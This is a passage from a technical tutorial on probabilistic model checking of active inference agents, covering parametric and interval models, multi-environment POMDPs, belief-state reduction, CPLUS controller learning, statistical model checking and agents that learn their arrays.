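
The better-informed agent crosses only 10% of the time after a "clear" reading, so it rarely crashes but also rarely gets across. A verifier who changed both numbers would conclude that a worse sensor makes the robot safer.

An environment that differs from the agent's model can also produce observations that have probability zero under that model. In the T-maze demo, the rat's model has a fully reliable cue. If the real cue is sometimes wrong, the rat may see "left", run left and get a shock, a sequence its model rules out. Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero. The result depends on how the programmer handled that case, so the verifier has to run the agent's code on such observations and put the result into the chain.

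### A formula for a whole range of worlds

Parametric model checking, which earlier covered every precision with one formula, can do the same for a range of worlds. The agent's crossing probabilities now stay fixed, and the symbols stand for properties of the world. Let $h$ be the share of paths that are hazardous and $f$ the rate at which the sensor reads a hazardous path as clear. On a hazardous path, the agent can cross blind, cross after a false "clear" or cross after a correct "hazard". With $q_0$, $q_1$ and $q_2$ for the crossing probabilities at beliefs 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the crash probability is

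$$h\big(q_0 + (1-q_0)(f q_1 + (1-f) q_2)\big) \approx h\,(0.0025 + 0.954 f)$$

Setting the formula to 0.10 gives the worst sensor that each hazard rate allows:

| Share of paths that are hazardous | Highest acceptable $f$ |
|---|---|
| 10% | any |
| 20% | 0.52 |
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.207 |
| 70% | 0.147 |
| 100% | 0.102 |

At the original hazard rate of 50%, the agent tolerates a misreading rate of at most about 0.207, barely more than the 0.2 it assumes. This small margin was not apparent from the pass at 0.097.

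Overall accuracy is also the wrong thing to specify. The formula omits how often the sensor reads a clear path as hazardous, because that mistake only prevents a successful crossing. A sensor that misreads 10% of hazardous paths and 70% of clear ones is also right 60% of the time, but it gives a crash probability of 0.049.

In general, the probability of reaching a target is one polynomial in the parameters divided by another, according to *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016). The crossing formula needs no division because the chain has no loops before the run ends. The rat that looked until one side led by two readings does have a loop, and if its cue has accuracy $a$, it finds the cheese with probability

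$$\frac{a^2}{a^2 + (1-a)^2}$$

This is 94% at an accuracy of 0.8, as before, but only 69% at 0.6.

The guarantee covers a region of parameter values, such as every combination of $h$ up to 0.5 and $f$ up to 0.2. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2019) defines the verification problem as checking whether all values in the region satisfy the requirement. The requirement holds throughout this example region, including at values that nobody would have thought to simulate.

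However, the formulas can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, even in a chain without loops, according to *Fine-Tuning the Odds in Bayesian Networks* (2021). An alternative is to divide the region into parts that pass, parts that fail and parts that remain unknown, and to keep dividing the unknown parts until they are small enough. The paper recommends parameter lifting for this.

Parameter lifting is fast because it temporarily lets the same parameter take different values in different states. Suppose that an agent with more time takes two readings of a hazardous path, with the sensor's error rate $f$ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, and the goal is to find the highest probability that the readings conflict. For one sensor with a fixed rate, this probability is $2f(1-f)$, which is at most 0.42. If the rate can differ between states, the worst case uses 0.3 for the first reading,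 then 0.1 after a "clear" and 0.3 after a "hazard", giving $0.3 \cdot 0.9 + 0.7 \cdot 0.3 = 0.48$. This exceeds the true maximum but is still a valid upper bound. Splitting the range at 0.2 and treating each half separately lowers the bound to 0.45, and further splits bring it closer to 0.42.

Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022) report in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* that current algorithms can analyse models with millions of states and thousands of parameters. Size alone should therefore not rule out analysing a closed-loop chain with finitely many beliefs.

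### Intervals

The lower and upper limits that earlier covered rounding errors in the softmax can also describe an uncertain world. PRISM has supported such interval models since version 4.8, which came out in July 2023 according to PRISM's *News*. For the crossing agent, the user has to change only two commands in the earlier listing. Here 40% to 50% of paths are hazardous, and the sensor misreads 15% to 25% of those:

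```
[] t=0 -> [0.5,0.6]:(haz'=0)&(t'=1) + [0.4,0.5]:(haz'=1)&(t'=1);
[] t=1 & haz=1 -> [q0,q0]:(out'=2)&(t'=3)
                + [(1-q0)*0.15,(1-q0)*0.25]:(b'=1)&(t'=2)
                + [(1-q0)*0.75,(1-q0)*0.85]:(b'=2)&(t'=2);
```

The agent's own crossing probability `q0` has an interval of width zero, because the agent is known exactly. PRISM's *Uncertain Models* explains that the queries `Pmin=?` and `Pmax=?` return the lowest and highest probability that a Markov chain's intervals allow. The crash probability ranges from 0.058 to 0.121, so the agent exceeds the limit of 0.10 in some of these worlds.

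If the user leaves some of the agent's choices open, the model is a decision process, and the query needs one `min` or `max` for the controller and another for the intervals, as in `Pmaxmin`. PRISM then searches for the controller with the best worst case, which helps with designing an agent but not with checking a fixed one.

The PRISM tutorial *Autonomous drone* is the closest published precedent for this procedure. A drone has to cross a 5-by-6 grid without hitting any of three obstacles, while wind may push it off course or hold it in place. Each disturbance has a probability of about 0.1, which becomes more uncertain towards the right edge. The user writes a fixed controller as a separate module, for example "fly up if the column is below 3, otherwise fly left", and studies how the result changes as the wind becomes less certain. Both setups separate a fixed controller from an uncertain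 world, but the drone's controller reads the drone's true position, whereas an active inference agent's module would read the agent's belief.

Intervals do not specify whether the world's transition probabilities can change during a run. Sen, Viswanathan and Agha distinguish two interpretations in *Model-Checking Markov Chains in the presence of Uncertainties*. In one, the probabilities are set within the intervals at the start of the run and stay fixed. In the other, they can change within the intervals before every step, as if an adversary were choosing them.

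For a single question such as "what is the highest probability of ever crashing?", both interpretations give the same answer. They can differ when a formula contains at least two probability operators. Suppose the chance of a false reading at the next step has an interval from 0.1 to 0.3, and the formula is "the chance is at most 0.2, or it is above 0.2", with one operator for each half. Every fixed chain satisfies this formula. Under the changing interpretation it is false, because neither half holds for all the choices the adversary could make. The recovery requirement in the earlier table, that a misled agent almost always corrects itself within five steps, also has two operators, so the verifier should find out which interpretation the tool implements before using it with intervals.

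Neither interpretation requires two intervals that describe the same sensor to take the same value. In the example with two conflicting readings, even a chain chosen once at the start may give the sensor a rate of 0.1 in one state and 0.3 in another, so both interpretations return 0.48 instead of 0.42. A passing result is therefore safe to rely on, but a failure is harder to interpret because it may depend on such inconsistent rates. In the crossing chain, each uncertain rate matters at only one state, so the worst case of 0.121 is exact.

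### A finite list of environments

Sometimes the verifier has a few complete descriptions of the world instead of ranges. Suppose three engineers disagree about the paths:

| Engineer | Hazardous paths | Hazards read as clear | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20% | 0.097 |
| B | 60% | 15% | 0.087 |
| C | 25% | 35% | 0.084 |

The agent passes under all three of the engineers' models. An interval model wide enough to include all three would also include an environment with B's hazards and C's sensor, where the crash probability is 0.202. None of the engineers thinks the environment is like that, so checking the agent against the list of three models is a fairer test.

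*Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2025) studies lists of this kind and also gives disagreement between experts as a reason for using them. The environments share their states, actions and observations, but may differ in how states change and how sensors behave. The paper also shows how to turn the list into one POMDP with several possible initial beliefs. For a fixed agent, the user only needs to add a variable that records which environment is the real one, let an unresolved choice in the first step set its value, and keep it constant afterwards. `Pmax` then returns the crash probability in the worst environment on the list.

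With a few environments, the verifier can also just check each one. But the number of combinations grows quickly: ten features of a building with three variants each give 59,049 environments. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, developed a method for such large lists, which they call hidden-model POMDPs. For a given finite-state controller, it works as follows:

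1. For each state and action, group the environments in which that action has the same effect. An obstacle in the far corner, for instance, makes no difference to the first move.
2. Combine the controller with these groups to form a single MDP. The controller chooses the action, and the remaining choice is which group of environments determines what happens next.
3. Pass this MDP to PAYNT, a verification tool, which finds an environment where the controller does worst and computes its value there.

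The largest example from Galesloot and colleagues had about 131,000 environments with 737 states each. Their method computes the exact worst case over the listed environments, and the environment stays the same throughout a run. They point out that methods for infinite sets of POMDPs typically let the environment change completely at every step, which can be overly conservative.

They designed this evaluation as part of a loop that trains controllers, but it works for any finite-state controller. It should therefore also work for an active inference agent with finitely many beliefs, though none of their experiments includes one. Their small grid example shows why a designer might want the test. An obstacle can be in any of three positions, and a controller optimised for one position hits it at least once on average in at least one of the other two. A controller trained on the worst cases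 can solve all three, with a value that corresponds to at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle.

### Where the ranges come from

According to Sen and colleagues, probabilities are uncertain because engineers estimate them from experiments or know too little about the surroundings. When engineers estimate a probability from experiments, the interval can be a confidence interval. Suppose a team tests the crossing agent's sensor on 100 hazardous paths and it reads 20 of them as clear. A 95% confidence interval for $f$ runs from about 0.13 to 0.29, so the crash probability is between 0.065 and 0.139 if half the paths are hazardous. The team can neither approve nor reject the agent on that evidence. At the same error rate, it would need about 13,000 tests to bring the upper end of the interval for $f$ down to 0.207. Improving the sensor or making the agent more cautious would probably be cheaper.

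The resulting guarantee depends on every interval containing its true value. If a model has 20 independently estimated intervals, each with 95% confidence, the chance that all of them do is about 36%. Using 99.75% intervals raises the overall confidence to at least 95%, but makes each interval wider.

A team can also use Bayesian inference, which produces a probability distribution over $f$ instead of an interval. With a uniform prior, the same 100 tests make it slightly more likely than not that $f$ is below 0.207. This is more informative than "undecided", but it depends on the prior, and a worst-case requirement still needs a cut-off.

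Uncertain numbers may also depend on each other. Suppose half the days are dry and half are wet. On dry days 20% of paths are hazardous and the sensor misreads 10% of hazards, while on wet days 80% of paths are hazardous and it misreads 30%. The simple averages, 50% and 20%, match the agent's assumptions and give the same crash probability as before, 0.097. But the agent crashes with probability 0.020 on dry days and 0.231 on wet ones, or 0.125 overall. It meets most hazards on wet days, when the sensor is less accurate, so the sensor misreads 26% of the hazards the agent meets.

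A verifier could build separate models of the weather, the sensor and the agent, and pass results between them. *Verification of Multi-Model Stochastic Systems* (Calinescu, Gerasimou and Getir Yaman, 2026) presents ULTIMATE, a framework for verifying systems described by several interdependent probabilistic models of different types. It can combine Markov chains, decision processes, partially observable models and stochastic games, in discrete or continuous time. It estimates parameters from data and expert knowledge by Bayesian or frequentist methods. Calinescu and colleagues say that existing tools cannot analyse such models jointly, and that their case studies confirm the framework is general and effective.

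For an active inference agent, linking separate models could allow weather, sensor wear and the agent's decisions each to have a model of suitable size. The case studies do not establish how well this would work for a chain whose states include beliefs. The links must also carry more than averages. In the weather example, if the weather model passes on only an average hazard rate and the sensor model only an average error rate, the combined answer is wrong even though both averages are correct.

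### When the real world is not on the list

None of these methods guarantees anything about a world outside the region, the intervals or the list. In one grid problem with about 12,000 possible arrangements, Galesloot and colleagues trained a controller on ten of them. Its worst value, where higher is better, was −149 among those ten but −220 over all the arrangements, so a verifier who had tested only the original ten would have overestimated the worst case considerably. Training with access to the whole set raised the worst value over all the arrangements to −206.

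Wider ranges help if the verifier has the right parameters and the wrong values. They do not help if the model lacks the relevant mechanism. In the crossing example, the path's condition never changes during a run. Suppose instead that a clear path can become hazardous between the reading and the crossing, because ice forms or a vehicle arrives, and that this happens with probability $r$. At the original accuracy, the crash probability becomes

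$$0.097 + 0.382\,r$$

A 1% chance is enough to raise it above 0.10. The engineers could have measured the sensor and the initial hazard rate perfectly and still missed this, because their model did not include that possibility.

People who know the site should choose which mechanisms to include, but some omissions will only show up in use. One way to notice them is to compare the crash rate predicted by the agent's model with the actual rate. The model predicts that about 20% of crossings after a "clear" reading will end in a crash, but with the poor sensor 40% would. To detect that difference with 80% probability and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the operator would need about 35 such crossings, and with the poor sensor about 14 of them would end in a crash. Testing the sensor on known hazards before deployment provides the same information without the crashes.

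## When there are too many belief states

To build a closed-loop chain, a program has to find every belief the agent can reach and run the agent's planner at each one. An agent with 4 actions and 5 possible observations can have 3.2 million different histories after five steps and about 10 trillion after ten. If the agent scores every action sequence, the planner also has to compute $4^d$ scores at each belief for planning depth $d$, which is 1,024 at depth five and about a million at depth ten.

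The number of beliefs can be far smaller than the number of reading sequences. In the crossing example (whose figures below are again hand calculations), the belief depends only on the *lead*, the number of "clear" readings minus the number of "hazard" readings. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence together, so the order of the readings makes no difference. Up to $k$ looks therefore give only $2k+1$ beliefs. For $k=20$, that is 41 beliefs from more than two million possible sequences of readings.

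This saving depends on the path's condition staying the same. If a clear path can ice over between looks, an early "clear" reading is weaker evidence than a recent one, so the order of the readings matters and twenty looks can produce up to two million beliefs. A softmax also always gives another look a nonzero probability, so without a deadline even the original agent can reach infinitely many beliefs.

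There are several ways to deal with this, listed below from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

### Unrolling to a deadline

If the requirement has a deadline, the program can stop exploring at the deadline and the result is still exact. It helps to put the deadline in the formula rather than in the states. With 100 decisions, the crossing agent can look no more than 99 times, which gives 199 beliefs and, with two path conditions, about 400 states. The query `P=? [ F<=101 "crash" ]`, which allows one extra step for the start, returns 0.123 at precision 4.

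Without a deadline, the program can still stop after some number of steps and send all the remaining probability to an extra state labelled "unknown". Two queries then give bounds on the crash probability:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `P=? [ F "crash" ]` | lower bound: no unexplored run crashes |
| `P=? [ F ("crash" \| "unknown") ]` | upper bound: every unexplored run crashes |

A requirement that limits crashes has to hold for the upper bound. For a requirement about success, the verifier counts unexplored runs as failures and uses the lower bound.

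*Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024) describes the tool STAMINA, which automates this for continuous-time Markov chains, where events such as chemical reactions happen at random times. STAMINA stops exploring a branch when its estimated probability falls below a threshold, passes the partial chain to PRISM or Storm, and returns a lower and an upper bound. The user chooses how far apart the bounds may be, and closer bounds take longer to compute.

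For the crossing agent, the bounds never get close. After 100 decisions they are 0.123 and 0.500 at precision 4, and 0.125 and 0.500 for the agent without randomness. The true values, calculated earlier, are 0.5 at precision 4 and 0.125 without randomness, so two very different agents get almost the same bounds. In most runs on a hazardous path, both agents are still looking when the exploration stops, and exploring 1,000 decisions would hardly help. If the agents had a "turn back" action and took it, those runs would end and the bounds would come together.

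### Merging equivalent states

Bisimulation minimisation also keeps the result exact. It merges states that have the same labels and lead to the same groups of merged states with the same probabilities. Symmetry can produce such states. For the rat at the cue, "cheese on the left, 80% sure of left" is equivalent to "cheese on the right, 80% sure of right" if the requirement only concerns shocks. Merging such pairs would roughly halve the number of states in the chain. The equivalence fails if the code always breaks ties in favour of the left arm, because the two situations are then no longer mirror images.

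A deadline makes more states equivalent. The crossing agent without randomness crosses only when its lead reaches 1. If the lead is −8 and five decisions remain, the lead cannot reach 1 in time, so the program can merge this state with every other state in which the agent can no longer cross before the deadline.

For the softmax agent, such states are only nearly equivalent because it could still cross by accident. At precision 4, the probability of crossing is at most about $10^{-7}$ per decision once "hazard" readings outnumber the others. Treating this probability as zero in the hopeless states changes the crash probability over 100 decisions by at most about 0.00001. The verifier can add this error to the result and still have a guarantee.

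### Rounding the beliefs

Rounding always makes the set of beliefs finite, but it usually gives no guarantee for a fixed agent. PRISM and Storm can compute bounds from a finite set of beliefs because the value of the *best* controller is convex, but the crash probability of a given agent may not be convex. The crossing agent without randomness looks when it is 68% sure that the path is clear and crosses when it is 70% sure, so rounding 68% to 70% makes it cross instead of look.

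The result is exact if the deployed agent rounds its beliefs in the same way. Programmers often limit an agent's beliefs to avoid numerical problems. Suppose a programmer limits the agent's lead to between −5 and 5, which keeps its belief in a clear path between about 0.1% and 99.9%. The agent then has at most 11 beliefs, and a checker can analyse it without a deadline.

However, the limit also changes the agent. Without randomness, the original agent never crosses three quarters of hazardous paths, as calculated earlier. The limited agent's lead never falls below −5, so six more "clear" readings than "hazard" readings are always enough to make it cross. This eventually happens on every hazardous path, after an average of 6,825 looks, so the crash probability rises from 0.125 to 0.5. The 0.5 figure is correct only if the deployed agent applies the limit as well as the verifier, in which case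 the limit has made the agent worse. Within 100 decisions, the two agents' crash probabilities differ by less than half a percentage point.

### Learning a finite-state controller from a planner

A verifier can also learn a small controller from the agent's decisions and check that controller, rather than simplify the agent's beliefs. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) presents one such method, CPLUS. It is based on Angluin's L\*, an algorithm that learns a finite automaton from the answers to queries about it.

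CPLUS looks for a controller that avoids bad observations with a probability above some threshold $\alpha$. It keeps a table in which each row is a sequence of past observations, each column is a possible continuation, and each entry contains the actions that a planner would take during that continuation. Histories with identical rows share a memory state. The method works as follows:

1. *Action queries.* CPLUS fills in the table by asking the planner for the best action after a given history. In the experiments the planner is DESPOT, which samples possible futures and searches the resulting tree. CPLUS stores each answer, so a history never gets two different actions.
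2. *Building a candidate.* When every one-observation extension of a row matches some existing row, the table defines a finite-state controller.
3. *Model-checking query.* Storm combines the candidate with the POMDP and computes the probability of staying safe. If it is above $\alpha$, CPLUS returns the candidate.
4. *Counterexample.* Otherwise, Storm returns a finite set of bad paths with a total probability of at least $1-\alpha$. CPLUS searches them for a history after which the candidate and the planner choose different actions. It adds a column that separates the histories it had wrongly grouped together, and returns to step 1.

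If the planner's own behaviour is safe enough, step 4 always finds a disagreement. A planner that agreed with the candidate along all those paths would follow them with the same probability, so it would be unsafe too. If CPLUS finds no disagreement, it reports failure.

In the paper's example, a robot on a 4-by-3 grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move succeeds 90% of the time. The robot has to stay safe forever with probability above 0.7. The first candidate always moves right, so it leaves the grid. Storm returns a path on which this happens, where the planner would have turned upward after three moves. The next candidate has four memory states and moves right three times, then alternates between two safe cells. It passes because all three moves succeed with probability $0.9^3 = 0.729$.

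Chakraborty and colleagues prove two theorems. The first is that if some controller stays safe with probability above $\alpha$, then some controller with finite memory does too. Any run that stays safe forever will almost surely reach a belief from which some controller can guarantee safety, and finite memory is enough from there on. The probability of reaching such a belief within $d$ steps approaches its limit as $d$ grows, so remembering the history up to some finite $d$ is enough to exceed $\alpha$.

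The second theorem states that any controller the algorithm returns meets the requirement, and that the algorithm is certain to return one if the planner behaves like a finite-state controller and exceeds the threshold by some margin. The margin is necessary because DESPOT maximises discounted reward, which only approximates the probability of staying safe. Chakraborty and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95 in the experiments and acknowledge that they did not calculate the resulting error for each problem. This error can make the search fail, but any certificate is still valid because Storm checks the undiscounted probability.

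### How well CPLUS performed

The experiments compare CPLUS with PAYNT, which tries out controllers of increasing size, and with Storm's own exploration of beliefs. Each tool had a limit of 600 seconds. The entries below show the number of memory states in the controller and the time taken:

| Problem | States | Observations | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm as planner | PAYNT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
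| Hallway | 16 | 3 | 25 in 78 s | 24 in 49 s | 5 in 1.4 s |
| Longer hallway | 24 | 3 | 20 in 69 s | 20 in 43 s | none |
| Hallway, 50 steps right, then down | 154 | 4 | 53 in 139 s | 53 in 23 s | none |
| Guess the missing card, 5 cards | 306 | 14 | 118 in 45 s | 47 in 16 s | none |
| Guess the duplicate card, 4 cards | 197 | 12 | 356 in 225 s | 108 in 184 s | none |
| Guess the duplicate card, 5 cards | 356 | 14 | none | none | none |
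| Cheese maze with unreliable moves | 15 | 8 | 14 in 8 s | 12 in 3 s | 1 in 0.01 s |
| Rover that must refuel | 270 | 36 | 3 in 5 s | 3 in 1.5 s | 1 in 0.07 s |
| Rover that samples rocks | 332 | 66 | 12 in 33 s | 26 in 16 s | 1 in 0.05 s |

PAYNT is much faster when a tiny controller is enough, but it fails on most problems that need a lot of memory. Storm alone reached the required probability on all nine problems. In the cheese maze, this took 232 seconds and 17 million beliefs, while CPLUS found a controller with 12 memory states.

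On a separate set of random grids in which the robot had to avoid holes forever, Storm explored up to 18 million beliefs per grid size but found no controller with a safety probability above zero. CPLUS solved all 20 grids at a threshold of 0.2, in about 5 to 7 seconds on average, but only 8 at 0.5. PAYNT solved all 20 at 0.2 and 19 at 0.5, in a hundredth of a second or less, because a single memory state was enough.

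CPLUS therefore solved no reported problem that both PAYNT and Storm failed to solve. Chakraborty and colleagues recommend it as one of several methods to try, which seems fair. CPLUS is more interesting for active inference because it can turn an existing planner into a controller that Storm can check.

CPLUS is limited here because its table grows with the number of possible observations, which is 125 for an agent with three senses and five possible readings for each. It also handles only safety, reaching a goal within a fixed number of steps, and reaching a goal while avoiding hazards.

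### Using an active inference agent as the planner

Nobody seems to have tried CPLUS with an active inference agent, but the method allows other planners in place of DESPOT. To answer an action query, the agent would start from its initial belief, process the history and return its next action.

The agent has to choose without randomness, so it should take its most probable action, as pymdp does by default, with a fixed rule for ties. If it sampled from a softmax, CPLUS would store one sample per history and treat it as the agent's rule. At precision 4, about one in 404 histories that end at a belief of 0.5 would get "cross" and the others "look", and the learner would search for a difference between these histories when there is none. In principle, the agent could return its whole distribution over actions, and Storm could check the resulting randomized controller, but this would require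 changes to CPLUS.

The certificate applies to the learned controller and not to the agent. Suppose the crossing agent without randomness has 20 decisions, and the requirement is to avoid a crash with probability above 0.85. Working through the method by hand gives three candidates:

| Controller | Situations it treats as the same | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|
| First candidate | "hazard" readings ahead by 1 or more | 0.28 |
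| Second candidate | ahead by 2 or more | 0.16 |
| Third candidate | ahead by 3 or more | 0.13 |
| The agent itself | none | 0.125 |

For example, the first candidate crosses after two "hazard" and two "clear" readings, while the agent looks again because its belief is back at 0.5. This disagreement leads to the second candidate. The third candidate passes and CPLUS stops, but this candidate still differs from the agent. It crosses after five "hazard" and then four "clear" readings, when the agent is still 80% sure of a hazard.

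A stricter threshold can require a much closer copy of the planner's policy. In a version of the missing-card game without a time limit, Chakraborty and colleagues obtained a controller from DESPOT with 40 memory states at a threshold of 0.2 and one with 337 at 0.5.

In the crossing example without a deadline, CPLUS would never finish. Every candidate limits the lead that "hazard" readings can build up, so the candidate eventually crosses every hazardous path, like the agent with the limit of −5. The agent itself crashes with probability only 0.125, but it needs infinitely many memory states, so the second theorem doesn't apply.

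A designer can deploy the learned controller instead of the agent. The controller needs almost no computation while running, and the certificate applies to it directly. But it has memory states rather than beliefs, so a label such as "sure but wrong" has no meaning unless a separate Bayesian filter runs alongside it.

If the designer wants to deploy the original agent, the verifier has to find out how often the agent disagrees with the learned controller. Their crash probabilities can differ by at most the probability that a run reaches a disagreement. If the verifier runs the agent 2,995 times and the controller would have made the same choices throughout, then with 95% confidence that probability is below 0.001, and the agent's crash probability is at most 0.001 above the controller's certified one.

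### Estimating by simulation

Simulation needs no list of beliefs, so it also works for agents that are too complicated for the other methods. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the general technique, statistical model checking, as random sampling of runs followed by statistical analysis. To estimate a probability to within $\varepsilon$ with an error risk of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have

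$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

independent runs, by Hoeffding's inequality. An error of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs, and an error of 0.0001 takes about 184 million. The number of belief states does not appear in the formula.

The runs can still take a long time. If each has 20 decisions and the planner needs a tenth of a second per decision, 18,445 runs take about 10 hours and 184 million take almost 12 years. Storing the action probabilities for each belief saves time when beliefs recur. The crossing agent has only 39 beliefs in 20 decisions, so it would need the planner 39 times.

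Rare events are harder to estimate by simulation. At precision 4, the original crossing agent with two decisions crosses after a "hazard" reading in about one run in 20 million, so 18,445 runs would almost certainly miss it. Importance sampling makes such events more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. For instance, the simulated agent could cross after half of its "hazard" readings, with each run in which it does so counting as about 0.0000002 of a run. Importance splitting copies runs that are getting close to the event and gives each copy a smaller weight.

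These methods can also give wrong answers with error margins that exclude the true value. In one test by Andriushchenko and colleagues, the probability of a queue overflowing within a time limit was $9.0 \times 10^{-8}$. After 30 minutes, a tool that uses importance sampling estimated $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$, with a 95% margin of $0.5 \times 10^{-8}$. A tool that uses splitting estimated $9.1 \times 10^{-8}$. On a different question about the same queue, the importance-sampling tool was far more precise than the splitting tool. A verifier should therefore test such a method on a version of the agent small enough for a model checker to solve exactly.

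### The cost of running the planner

All of these methods run the agent's planner many times, so a faster planner makes each of them more practical. Paul, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *On Efficient Computation in Active Inference*, point out that eight actions and a planning depth of 15 already give 35 trillion action sequences. They compare how the work grows for three kinds of planner. The last column applies their formulas to 100 states, 4 actions and a depth of 30:

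| Planner | Growth of the work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with fixed action sequences | states × actions^depth | about $10^{20}$ |
| Sophisticated inference, full search | (states × actions)^depth | about $10^{78}$ |
| Dynamic programming | states × actions × depth | 12,000 |

Dynamic programming starts at the final step, scores every action there, and works backwards, so it reuses each score instead of recalculating it for every sequence. Sophisticated inference can also save work by ignoring unlikely branches, but it may then miss a preferred outcome further ahead.

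The figure of 12,000 assumes an agent that can see the true state. With noisy observations, a full plan would need scores for beliefs, and there may be infinitely many. Paul and colleagues nevertheless tested their planner on grids where a quarter of the movements and observations were noisy. With fixed goals, it did about as well as Dyna-Q, a standard reinforcement learning method. Their formula for choosing an action uses the latest observation rather than the full belief. If the code does the same and the agent's arrays are fixed, a verifier need only store that observation and the step number, which makes the chain far smaller. But such an agent would treat a "clear" reading that follows five "hazard" readings like any other "clear" reading.

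A different planner can also change the agent's behaviour completely. Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors*, compare planners in a small maze where one of two locations is the goal. A cue shows which one, but then sends the agent to a random place, so a good plan has to say what to do in each place. They ran each planner 100 times:

| Planner | Runs that visited the cue | Runs with the best outcome |
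|---|---|---|
| Standard, with fixed action sequences | 55% | 12% |
| Sophisticated inference | 100% | 95% |
| Variational, later actions can depend on the state | 100% | 98% |
| Variational, later actions cannot depend on the state | 100% | 1% |

The variational planners optimise a distribution over future states and actions instead of searching a tree. Nuijten and de Vries don't claim that this is faster, and their planner used 1,000 optimisation steps for each decision with a depth of only three. The last two planners in the table have the same objective, yet one almost always succeeds and the other almost never does. A verifier who switches to a faster planner to reduce the computation needed to build the chain could therefore be checking an agent that behaves very differently.

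In this maze, a substitute would probably be unnecessary. The maze has seven locations, two possible goals, and a knob with five settings that controls how reliable movements are. If the agent can see its location and the knob, it can have at most 105 beliefs, since it either knows which location is the goal or has no information about it. If its plans also don't depend on the step number, a verifier could compute the exact success probability with at most 105 runs of the planner. The 100 simulated episodes, with up to five decisions each, may have taken almost 500 runs and left a 95% confidence interval of 93% to 100% for the best planner's success probability.

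## Agents that learn, and agents with neural networks inside

The agents so far had fixed arrays, from which a program could compute every belief and action probability. Many active inference agents learn their arrays from experience or use neural networks for some of their computations, which makes the closed-loop chain larger or impossible to build exactly.

Results that hold for every controller in an environment model still cover such agents. Results about one particular agent need methods that suit the learned part. (The figures for the crossing example are again hand calculations.)

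### Learning the arrays

An active inference agent with discrete arrays usually learns by counting. For each hidden state, it keeps one positive number per observation. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which expresses uncertainty about a list of probabilities. The agent's estimate of $P(o \mid s)$ is the count for $o$ in state $s$ divided by the total for that state. After observing $o$, the agent adds its belief in each state to the matching count:

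$$a_{o,s} \leftarrow a_{o,s} + b(s)$$

Some programs multiply the added amount by a learning rate, and the same method works for B.

The counts affect every later belief and score, so they are part of the agent's memory and the chain has to include them. Suppose first that the agent always knows the hidden state, so that each update adds 1 to a single count. After $n$ updates, the number of possible ways to fill $k$ cells is

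$$\binom{n+k-1}{n}$$

The crossing agent's A array has 4 cells, one for each combination of two path conditions and two readings, so 20 updates can lead to 1,771 different arrays. With 25 cells, 20 updates can lead to about 1.8 trillion.

In practice, updates are usually fractional, which is worse because almost every history can then produce different counts. An agent that is 80% sure a path is clear adds 0.8 to one count and 0.2 to another. The new counts change its next belief, which changes the next update, so the order of the readings matters. The counts also keep growing, so the chain is infinite without a deadline. With a short deadline, a program can still unroll the chain and get an exact answer.

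For longer runs, the simplest solution is to stop the learning and check the agent with the arrays it has at that point. Suppose the crossing agent's sensor is really right only 60% of the time. The agent starts with counts of 2 and 8 for "clear" and "hazard" readings on a hazardous path, which express its assumed error rate of 20%. Engineers then test the sensor on known hazardous paths, let the agent count the results, and freeze the counts. If 40% of the tests give a false "clear", the results at precision 4 are:

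| Tests before freezing | Learned error rate on hazards | Crash probability | Probability of a successful crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.192 | 0.288 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.131 | 0.196 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.094 | 0.139 |

The agent meets a limit of 0.10 if the engineers stop its learning after 100 tests, but not if they stop it after 20. Each result applies to the deployed agent only until it starts learning again.

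If a programmer freezes the agent's arrays but leaves in the expected free energy term for learning about them, the agent will keep seeking information that it can no longer store.

A deployed agent can keep learning under a guarantee if it updates its counts only between runs and the program rejects any update that takes the learned numbers outside a range the verifier has checked. In this example, the crash probability stays below 0.10 as long as the learned error rate on hazards is between 0.38 and 0.8 at the start of each run. Above 0.8, the agent would take a "hazard" reading as evidence for a *clear* path and could start crossing after it. The guarantee assumes that the real sensor is at least 60% accurate and that the agent's other arrays stay fixed.

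Without such tests, learning won't necessarily correct a wrong model. Suppose the same agent looks once at each of many new paths and never finds out which ones were hazardous. Half of the readings are "clear" whether the sensor's accuracy is 60% or 80%, so the readings contain no information about its accuracy. After each "clear" reading, the agent adds 0.8 to the count for a clear path and 0.2 to the count for a hazardous one, because it already assumes 80% accuracy. On average, its estimate stays at 80% while the counts grow, so the agent becomes more certain of that estimate even when the true accuracy is 60%.

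### Learning with a fixed set of belief states

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2024) presents an active inference agent that learns without deep neural networks. Its model is a graph with a fixed number of nodes, called clones, for each observation. The clones of an observation can come to represent different situations that produce it. Weighted edges between clones represent the transitions the agent expects after each action.

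In one test, a simulated animal has to wait one step after a light comes on before pressing a lever for food. The observation "light on, hungry" occurs both before and after the wait, so the agent needs a separate clone of it for each case. With three observations and two clones for each, the agent has six belief states. The other test is a 3-by-3 grid in which the agent smells food at four intensities and some cells smell the same. With three clones per observation, the agent has 12 belief states.

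While the agent learns, the set of its possible memory states is effectively infinite. The grid agent has up to $12 \cdot 4 \cdot 12 = 576$ real-valued edge weights. It strengthens edges that led to a series of correct predictions and lets all weights decay towards their initial values, so the weights depend on both the number and the timing of correct predictions.

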